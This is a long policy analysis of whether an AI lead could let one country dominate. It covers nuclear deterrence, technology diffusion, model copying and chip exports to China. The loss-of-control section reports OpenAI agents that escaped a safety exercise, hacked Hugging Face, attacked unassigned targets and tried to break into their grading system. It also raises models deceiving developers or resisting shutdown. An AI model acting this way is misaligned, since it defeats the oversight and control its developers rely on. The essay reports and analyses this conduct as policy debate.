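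His example is North Korea, which has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads, but it can't safely invade and hasn't been able to make the Kim family give up its weapons. A country made rich by AI would have even more of the advantages that have failed against North Korea.

AI would change this if it let a country destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they were used. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead in AI might make such a strike possible. Missile submarines are the hardest target because they hide in the ocean. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing research ten times as fast. In that scenario, navies have detectors by 2040 that nobody expected until the end of the century, before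 the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines has made its first deployment.

This is a good reason to worry about relying on submarines alone, because they take decades to plan and build. But the attacker would also need time to manufacture the sensors and spread them through the oceans. It would then have to destroy every submarine and every mobile launcher on land at about the same time. The defender would probably notice some of this. One of Fearon's colleagues suggests that if the oceans became transparent, countries could put missile submarines in lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai. Russia has already been developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, partly because it was worried about American missile defences.

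AI could also simulate an attack far better than today's planners can. Fearon responds that any simulation rests on assumptions that a government could not check against a real nuclear war. A government that attacked on the strength of a simulation would risk losing its cities if the simulation were wrong. This argument supports the doubts of Matt Sheehan and the nuclear specialists he cites.

Fearon concedes that deterrence would fail if AI could brainwash the people in charge of the weapons, which is close to one of Amodei's fears. But he objects that if we assume superintelligence can do anything physics allows, no policy could protect anyone. Racing to build it would then make little sense, he argues, since nobody could trust even their own government with it. That is a fair objection to planning around unlimited powers, but it doesn't rule out smaller-scale manipulation. An AI that deceived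 a few key officers during a crisis might do a lot of damage.

Nuclear weapons also protect only what a country would risk destruction to defend. Fearon thinks AI could help armies take less important territory, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses AI would usually favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground where sensors can find them. So AI might decide a very important war without letting the winner dominate its rival.

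#### Power through adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding's diffusion theory of power, set out in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), gives a different account of how technology makes countries strong. He argues that technologies useful throughout an economy change the balance of power over decades, and that the countries that adopt them most widely gain the most. These countries need many people with the right practical skills more than they need a few brilliant inventors.

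In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the chemical industry, but the United States overtook the other powers by using machine tools across its economy and training many mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and several kinds of computer chip, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economic power. But American businesses made wider use of computers, and Japan fell behind.

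If AI follows this pattern, having the best model for a year won't decide much. This could favor Beijing, whose AI+ policy focuses on adoption, but Ding has also argued, in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2023), that China is worse at spreading new technology through its economy than at inventing it. Its companies may not use AI agents well, despite the government's ambitious targets for them.

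The history may be a poor guide if AI can help companies adopt it. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity partly because managers had to redesign buildings and workers had to learn new skills. A superintelligent system could write the software, redesign the production line and train the staff, and companies could use it over the internet. This should make adoption much faster in offices and laboratories. In mines, hospitals and armies, adoption would still depend on machinery, laws and people who may not want to change. So the diffusion theory is a reason to think sudden domination less likely, but it applies least well to software, where Mythos has already shown how quickly AI can have an effect.

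### Premise 4: Rivals won't be able to copy it in time

So far, Chinese rivals have stayed close, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed, and distillation probably explains only part of their success.

Suppose that AI's capability doubles every three months. A country with a 12-month lead is then four doublings ahead, so its AI is 16 times as capable. If copying cuts the gap to three months, the advantage shrinks to a factor of two. The result depends heavily on the speed of progress, and TasteVal alone supplies two very different doubling times:

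| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a 12-month lead | Advantage from a 3-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16 times | 2 times |
| 14.6 months | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |

This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. "Capability" has no agreed unit, and nobody knows what a country could do with AI 16 times as capable. The calculation assumes that both countries progress at the same constant rate, whereas Amodei expects the leader to pull away. It also ignores how many copies of its AI each country can run. A country with AI half as capable but ten times as many chips might be stronger, although the United States currently has the advantage in chips.

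Distillation may not keep the gap small, because a company can only distil a model whose outputs it can get. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, stresses that companies have unreleased models more powerful than the ones they sell. If a company used its best model only for its own research, competitors couldn't distil it. The company would give up a lot of revenue, but that might be worthwhile if the model could quickly build a better one. So if AI does take over AI research, the success of Chinese companies so far may be weak evidence of how they will do later.

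Spies could still steal a model or the methods behind it. Anthropic evidently thinks that even a few facts could help a competitor, since it told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". CNAS recommends that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. That advice assumes that the United States could catch up by copying.

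A thief would also need chips to run the model. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's best chips also use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work. The 7% figure covers only these two sites; earlier figures put total AI computing capacity in the United States at about five times China's.

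In Cotra's simple model, if labour and computing are equally important for finding better methods, a laboratory with 7% of its competitor's computing and the same labour would make discoveries roughly a quarter as fast. In practice it would be slower still once AI did most of the research, because it would have fewer chips to run AI researchers on. But it could start with ideas that others had already shown to work, an advantage the leader would not have.

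A rival might also act before the leader's advantage became decisive. CNAS wants the United States to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and Chinese officials could make similar plans against the United States. Sabotage or an attack on data centres could end the lead, but it could also start a war that neither side wanted. Secrecy would make the leader less likely to be attacked, but a rival that couldn't see the leader's progress might assume the worst.

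### The weakest premise

The third premise is the weakest, at least if superior power means the ability to dominate another nuclear-armed country, because it is hard to see how even a large lead would remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. The fourth has held up worse so far, since Chinese companies have stayed close. But they did so while people still led most AI research and American companies sold access to many of their best models, and copying could become much harder if the first two premises come true. A leader could still gain a great deal of wealth, influence and military strength, which is a good reason to want to be ahead but doesn't make second place hopeless.

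Outsiders could see some of the evidence that might change this conclusion. If China or the United States suddenly rushed to build new ways of delivering nuclear weapons, its leaders might have learned that their submarines were no longer safe. Other signs would be armed forces turning AI's designs into working weapons within months, or attackers with models like Mythos keeping their access to military networks despite determined efforts to remove them. Slow deployment and successful repairs would support Fearon's argument.

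Three things would help test the other premises. Congress or another trusted body could see METR's redacted evidence. Google, OpenAI and the Chinese companies could let evaluators make the same measurements METR made at Anthropic. And if American companies managed to stop distillation, the next generation of Chinese models would show how much of the Chinese companies' progress had depended on it.

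## How seriously each group takes loss of control

A country gains much less from leading in AI if it loses control of its own systems. People in all three groups now warn that AI could escape human control, sometimes in almost identical words. The American companies mean something fairly specific by this, but Chinese officials use a word with at least four meanings. Many American politicians who warn of the danger are thinking of China's AI rather than America's.

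### What the companies fear

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 people signed it, including chief executives and chief scientists. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately slow the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools (Fortune, 2026). Within days, the number of signatories had passed 1,300. Among them, the programmer Simon Willison highlighted Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI and now at Safe Superintelligence.

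The signers asked for less than the letter's title suggests. They wanted "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, still takes the letter as unmistakable evidence that many employees expect automated research to accelerate soon and are "terrified" of what might follow. It is good evidence that they expect the acceleration, but weaker evidence of terror, because the letter is cautious and people could sign it alongside their own chief executive.

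Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned on September 8 and left the industry after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) stresses that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake. Coxon argued that researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also objected to private companies making such a decision alone.

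Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The percentage is a personal guess that nobody can check. His admission about the plan is more informative, because his job is to know whether one exists, and he had a reason not to say this while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

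Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI's growing role in building its successors could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. The other is the incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face. He says the agents attacked targets nobody had assigned, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but he worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally disobedient swarm could hijack computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He is extrapolating mainly from one incident, though he says milder ones have happened at other companies, including his own.

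Amodei saw little point in earlier calls for a pause. In 2023, he writes, models were too weak to deceive or cheat in any serious way, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in instructive ways, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

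OpenAI's leaders have described a different danger from Amodei's swarm, which pursues goals that nobody gave it. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes a memo that Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published on November 30. They wrote that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Such an AI might want exactly what people want, but people would understand too little of what it was doing to correct a mistake. Better training could fix the swarm without solving this problem. Altman and Brockman therefore want companies to adopt shared limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and to prove that their safeguards work before exceeding each limit.

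### Amodei's plan

In September Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and those countries' governments would try to reach an agreement with China. He said none of this meant halting the training of new models.

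On November 30, the same day as OpenAI's memo, he outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises its five parts:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would have to assess a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
- **Testing.** The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both their release and their training.
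- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside the companies, as supervisors do in some banks.
- **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- **Thresholds.** Companies could not train or use models above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

Anthropic also took some steps on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable, and it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It is moving over 100 more technical staff to safety and security, and it has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. These steps go further than the plan in its October prospectus, which, according to Mowshowitz, was to slow down only if the whole industry did.

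These delays are short compared with the year or two that Amodei wants. Even if each wait held up progress by its full length, the delays would take four to six generations of models to add up to a year under the proposed law, and 26 under Anthropic's 14-day rule. The thresholds could delay progress much longer, depending on where the government set them and how strictly it enforced them.

Most of Amodei's competitors support him, at least in general terms. Altman agreed within hours of the September essay, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed its direction. In November Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Parekh reports that the main dissenter in September was Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips that customers might be in less of a hurry to buy during a slowdown.

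### "Regulatory capture"

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, argued against the plan in September, saying that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). In November he called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules that protect it from competition. He said audits and evaluators were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that the plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

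Amodei's outline partly answers this criticism by exempting companies far from the frontier, but a start-up that reached the frontier would still have to pay for evaluations that Anthropic can easily afford. Amodei also asks for two things that a company seeking protection wouldn't usually want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the federal law shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits. The bill Anthropic was circulating in October would have overridden some state laws, so his critics have reason to wait for the legal text.

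Sacks is right that any company can slow itself down, and Anthropic has now done so a little, but it can't slow its competitors. Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging", presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. The companies do need Washington's permission for those kinds of coordination.

Other critics think that companies with these beliefs should stop. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic consider their companies' strongest internal models too dangerous to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Mowshowitz objects to Amodei's "race to the top", the strategy of building AI carefully and successfully enough that competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices. Setting that example requires Anthropic to race towards superintelligence, which encourages others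 to race too. Mowshowitz thinks the example doesn't justify this, because even Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate". Karpf questions why the industry should police itself at all, and would take Amodei only seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power.

Some researchers doubt that the warnings are sincere. Scientific American points out that Anthropic made an earlier call for a pause days after filing confidentially to sell shares. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained that the big companies were all joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning it announced its speed limit, which suggests that investors didn't expect the policy to cost it much.

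Besides fearing that authoritarian states will build advanced AI first, Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and would deprive people of AI's benefits. He also believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says of Anthropic that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. All might be better off if everyone slowed down, but each expects to lose if it slows down alone.

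This explains why no company stops, but it means Anthropic would stop only if it concluded that safe AI is impossible. Having no plan for making superintelligence safe, which is how Hubinger describes the present, isn't enough. Amodei's proposed thresholds would reverse the burden of proof, because a company couldn't go ahead until it had made matching gains in safety. He is asking the government to impose a stricter rule than Anthropic has adopted for itself. That isn't necessarily hypocritical, since it would bind his competitors too, but it makes his position depend on a law that Congress may never pass.

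### Four meanings of "controllable"

Chinese officials have demanded "controllable" (可控, *kekong*) AI for years. Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 Shanghai conference, warns that the control they have in mind varies widely. The word can refer to at least four things:

- **Political control:** the AI produces nothing that threatens the Party's authority.
- **Cybersecurity:** outsiders can't break into the system or steal its data.
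- **Domestic supply:** the system meets Xi's demand for self-reliance. This is probably what officials in Wuhan meant by "autonomously controllable AGI".
- **Obedience:** the AI does what its makers intend, and people can stop it if it doesn't.

A model that ran on Huawei's chips, resisted hackers and refused to discuss the Tiananmen massacre would be controllable in the first three ways, but it could still deceive its developers. So officials who promise controllable AI may not be thinking about the danger that worries Amodei.

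Xi has recently used a more specific term, 失控 (*shikong*, "loss of control"). According to Arcesati, he raised this danger in January 2026 at the Politburo's study session on future industries, but he was speaking about new technologies in general. His first known mention of losing control of AI in particular was in his Shanghai speech in July. In that speech he also asked how people should get along with "thinking machines", and distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones (内生和衍生风险). Inherent risks arise within the technology, so Arcesati thinks the distinction may show concern about flaws in the models themselves. But she finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the way foreign safety researchers do.

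Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a "subtle but meaningful" change in how China's leaders talk about AI safety. They used to mention it near the end of their remarks on AI, if at all, but Xi gave it a prominent place in Shanghai and at a national science conference a few days earlier. While Chinese models were far behind, Lu says, officials thought it was enough to regulate how people used them. Now that Chinese companies are near the frontier, officials have more reason to worry about the models themselves.

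Party writers at first gave Xi's words a milder meaning. The day before he spoke, the Party's main theoretical journal published an essay in which human control included preserving people's judgement and power as AI spreads. In August, 陈志敏 (Chen Zhimin, 2026) explained Xi's demand that AI remain "always under human control" in *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径*, an article for *People's Daily*. Chen took it to mean that algorithms must not replace human value judgements and that nobody should use AI to manipulate society, both of which are dangers even if AI never disobeys anyone.

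### The *Qiushi* article

On November 16, the same theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published a much stronger warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints (脱离人类约束). The article adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI may develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and there may even be major risks that "threaten human survival" (威胁人类生存).

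The term for the explosion is 智能爆发, literally an eruption of intelligence. Qing Yuan says that AI *may* develop such goals and that the threat to survival *may* appear, but doesn't use "may" about the explosion itself. Chinese has no articles, so the phrase could mean "the" explosion, which is expected, or "an" explosion, which might happen. Elsewhere, Qing Yuan writes that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution and that traditional assessment methods can't predict the limits of their abilities. This is very close to Amodei's argument about recursive self-improvement.

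One interpretation is that the leadership has changed its mind. The warnings became more specific over ten months, moving from new technologies in general to AI and then to human survival, while American companies were reporting their own incidents. The editors of *Qiushi*, an organ of the Party's Central Committee, would hardly have printed such a sentence if the leadership considered the idea foreign alarmism. On November 27 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeated the passage on the journal's website. This is only slight further evidence, because the editors were reprinting nearly the whole first part of the article, though they could have left the sentence out.

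The other interpretation is that one writer holds this view and that it serves China's diplomacy. The warning is a single sentence, after passages on faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and military AI that could escalate a war. Qing Yuan then argues that no country can manage such risks alone, which supports the case for China's new World AI Cooperation Organization. The article also blames "individual countries" for using export controls to split the AI supply chain. According to Lu, as Chinese models catch up, sharing other countries' worries about AI helps China look like a credible leader, which gives officials a reason to take up the subject whatever they privately believe.

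Qing Yuan's remedies fit the diplomatic interpretation better. Qing Yuan recommends laws, monitoring, early warnings, emergency plans and safety red lines, but no limits on training and no delay. Qing Yuan also wants countries to begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Someone who expected an intelligence explosion soon would probably want to start with something more urgent. The article ends by calling AI a "thousand-*li* horse", a legendary horse that can run hundreds of kilometres in a day, which people must learn to ride well.

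The article shows a Party writer can now say that AI might threaten human survival, which is a real change. It doesn't show that Xi believes this, because he has used only the broader phrase. Regulation would be better evidence of how seriously China's leaders take the risk. Lu says China still places only modest requirements on the general models behind its AI products. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may offer. If regulators started testing whether models deceive their developers or resist being shut down, they would be treating control as a matter of whether models obey people, as well as of censorship and security.

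### How far the fear has reached Washington

The companies' warnings met what PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) calls "political intransigence" in Washington. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks sided with Trump in calling the AI panic a hoax and suggested that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated". The response from Anthropic's head of alignment research, who admitted that the company had no plan, casts doubt on the idea that Anthropic arranged it. By late October, lawmakers and White House officials were coming to see AI executives as a political liability, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). Amodei's November proposals were also poorly received, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports.

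The White House made one concession, a voluntary accord that the leading companies signed there on September 29, promising to police themselves. Amodei says the accord encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But companies can break it without legal consequences.

A small but active minority in Congress, including the sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence, fears losing control of AI. In the administration, Pete Hegseth acknowledged in a memo to the armed forces that AI might be imperfectly aligned and chose to accept the risk, which makes the memo more revealing than Scott Bessent's talk of keeping humans in command.

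### Do they mean the same danger?

Qing Yuan and Amodei both take loss of control seriously. They describe AI that improves itself, acquires goals its makers didn't intend and endangers everyone, whichever country built it. Sanders and a few other members of Congress fear the same thing. Altman and Brockman have a slightly different worry, about AI too complex for people to follow. It resembles Chen's concern that algorithms will take over human judgement. In both cases, people could lose control to machines that never act against them. But Chen's warning applies to ordinary software as well as superintelligence.

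Xi's phrase is broad enough to cover all of these dangers. Almost any government could agree that AI should stay under human control, but they would disagree about which humans should control it. An AI that obeyed every order from the Party would be fully controllable in Beijing's sense, but it would also be the tool of repression that Amodei fears.

The groups also differ over whose AI is the problem. Amodei and Hubinger talk about their own company's models as well as other people's. Qing Yuan writes of "frontier models" without saying whose they are. At the 2025 House hearing, Nathaniel Moran and Anthropic's Jack Clark both spoke of loss of control mainly as a danger from China. Politicians who worry mainly about other countries' AI getting out of control have a reason to stay ahead of those countries, but little reason to slow AI development in their own.

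## Whether spending, chip policy and regulation match the words

Anyone who believes advanced AI will give one side a decisive advantage has reason to hoard chips and strong models, while anyone who expects a long contest over markets can sell them and wait. Each group acts as if it holds some of both beliefs, and the Trump administration's actions differ most from its words.

### What the companies have risked

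Four American technology companies planned to invest a total of $650 billion in 2026. The average, more than $160 billion each, is about nine times what Alibaba planned to invest per year. The American companies are also borrowing heavily. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Companies must repay such debt even if the investments it funds fail.

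Heavy spending shows confidence in demand more than belief in superintelligence, since cloud companies rent out much of what they build. Low spending in China doesn't show doubt, because companies there can't freely buy the best chips. *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (Albergotti, 2025) cites Senate testimony that quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in July 2024, "Money has never been the problem for us," and blamed the bans on chip shipments.

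Companies have also held back products. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners and later paused general releases of new frontier models. These decisions give up sales while competitors keep selling. But a company can still use a model it withholds from customers, and it might withhold its best model just to automate its research before anyone could copy its methods. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones is harder to explain that way, because it slows Anthropic's own research, if only briefly.

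Anthropic took a bigger risk in February 2026, when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons and was labelled a supply-chain risk. Its Pentagon contract was worth $200 million, about 0.01% of the $2 trillion that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought the company might be worth. The contract therefore mattered less than the danger that the label would scare away other customers, or that an angry administration would punish the company further as it prepared to sell shares.

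The refusal matches Dario Amodei's warning that democratic governments could also abuse AI. It fits less easily with his argument that democracies must stay ahead of China, since if that were his only concern, he would have given the American armed forces whatever they asked for. Amodei evidently holds both beliefs, and his company accepted a loss when they conflicted. The Pentagon was prepared to lose one of the strongest models available rather than accept two restrictions. That is odd, because the department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, had ordered it to become "AI-first" a month earlier, though he may have expected other companies to supply what it needed.

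On the whole, the companies have spent far more because they believe in AI's power than they have given up because of its dangers. Even Anthropic, whose head of alignment science warns of human extinction, has announced delays of only weeks.

### Selling Nvidia's chips to China

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 to keep "as large of a lead as possible", as Chris McGuire puts it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*.

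The Trump administration changed course on chip exports to China several times in 2025. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes the first three changes. In April, officials halted exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the existing limits. In July, after intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, they allowed exports of the H20 again, along with AMD's competing MI308. In August, they announced that the government would take a 15% fee on the sales.

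Chinese officials then told companies to stop buying the H20, citing security concerns. Albergotti reports that some people in the White House saw this as a win for Huawei, which no longer had to compete with the H20, and looked for a chip good enough for Beijing to allow in. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the U.S. government received a 25% cut. He did not include Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or their successor, Rubin, according to The National (2025).

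Officials and their allies gave several reasons for the decision:

- **Jobs and innovation.** Trump said President Biden had forced American companies to spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted, which slowed innovation and hurt workers.
- **Market share.** The White House hoped to win American companies more of the Chinese market and get developers there to build on American standards.
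- **Huawei's progress.** Trump thought the security risk was lower because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance, according to a source quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025).
- **Dependence.** Huang argued that selling China less powerful chips would keep it from developing its own.

McGuire disagrees about Huawei. He says the H200 was more than six times as powerful as the best American chip then available in China, and better than anything Huawei planned to make for at least two years. His view and the one he disputes may both be true, because Huawei can match a powerful system by linking many weaker chips. But McGuire points out that Huawei can't make nearly enough chips to replace Nvidia.

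The Commerce Department put Trump's decision into effect on January 15, 2026. Officials had previously refused licences for the H200 and AMD's similar MI325X by default. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) required them to consider each application on its merits. Exporters had to show that sales to China wouldn't delay any American customer's order, and they could ship China no more than half as many of a given chip as they had shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory also had to test the chips.

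The bureau, which runs export controls for the department, wrote that these conditions were meant to stop China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's, a much less ambitious aim than keeping the largest possible lead. The bureau also left the old presumption in place for Chinese companies' sites abroad, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore. Officials may have wanted to stop Chinese cloud companies from taking foreign customers from American rivals.

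The government collects its 25% as an import tariff, which Nvidia pays when it brings the chips from Taiwan, where they are made, to the United States for testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that this is legal. Export law forbids fees connected with a licence, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia has little reason to sue, because if it won, the government could refuse the licences.

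By May 11 the department had approved exports of 879,868 chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. They included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The Pentagon has linked all three companies to the Chinese military. McGuire had estimated that three million H200s would at least triple the computing power that China could add at home in 2026. At that rate, the approved chips would have raised it by at least 58%, though the companies didn't complete all the sales.

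### Why the sales fit a contest over markets

Huang's argument about dependence only works over many years. If Chinese developers go on writing programs for Nvidia's chips for ten years, Huawei loses the customers and revenue it needs to improve, and Washington gains a supplier's influence. But if superintelligence arrives in 2027, as some American forecasters expect, the number of good chips each country has now matters far more than which chips Chinese developers would have preferred in 2035. Someone who thought AI would soon decide who dominates the world would also think 25% of the price far too little in exchange for letting China buy the chips.

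The policy may not even keep customers. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, another of the Council's experts, thinks Beijing is buying American chips now to learn how to do without them later. Albergotti agrees that China will pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington does, but he concludes that export controls help in the short term and do little in the long term. For people who expect the contest to end soon, the short-term effect matters most.

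One explanation for the sales doesn't depend on anyone's view of AI. China dominates the supply of rare earth minerals, which American manufacturers need for batteries and other important technologies. An official who considered the H200 dangerous might still have agreed to sell it to keep those minerals coming. It is hard to tell how much this mattered, but Trump was trying to preserve a fragile trade truce throughout 2026.

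### The fight over enforcement

Officials who wanted tighter controls had trouble getting them even when the president agreed. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), which relies on six unnamed sources, reports that Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips to China in May, August and November 2026, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled each time. In the Oval Office on November 5, Bessent, Hegseth and Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued for controls, while Lutnick warned that they would start a trade war. Trump sided against Lutnick, who then offered to "develop some options and come back". A Commerce Department spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick earlier that day.

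Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese companies, was the main company under suspicion.

Days later the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen the bureau issue a rule it hadn't written. Bessent says nothing else would matter if China pulled away in AI, and his department's work on the rule is consistent with that view.

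The rule, which took effect on November 19, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies "significant" computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 570 of the most powerful chips that January's rule allowed. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences for most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

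The administration was now restricting Chinese companies that rented the equivalent of several hundred chips abroad, after letting Tencent buy up to 150,000 at home. The chips for rent abroad include newer ones that Nvidia can't sell to China, which partly explains the difference. But the same rule abolished an export classification for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Biden administration had created it in January 2025, and the Trump administration had said in May that it wouldn't enforce it. Officials who thought a finished model could decide the balance of power would have wanted to improve that control.

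On November 20 Bessent said "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions. This is hard to reconcile with his warnings about losing to China, but by then his position conceded little. Nvidia had announced three days earlier that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

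Trump seemed torn. He suggested that Lutnick may have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A president can reasonably weigh a trade agreement against chip controls if AI is one important industry among several.

Members of Congress have been more consistent, at least in what they say. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened a hearing with Huang on December 3 by saying that the race was about preserving American "sovereignty and dominance for generations to come" and "not simply about market share", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused the government of letting Huang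 put profits ahead of national security. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China, and that the committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17.

Senators give up little by holding hearings. Congress could have stopped the H200 sales by law, and one House bill would have required congressional approval for each licence to export such chips. A year after Trump's announcement, Congress hasn't passed that bill or any other limiting the sales.

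### When a model looks like a weapon

The administration has been much stricter about a few American models than about chips for China. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed off the market until July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts these events and calls the result a de facto licensing system.

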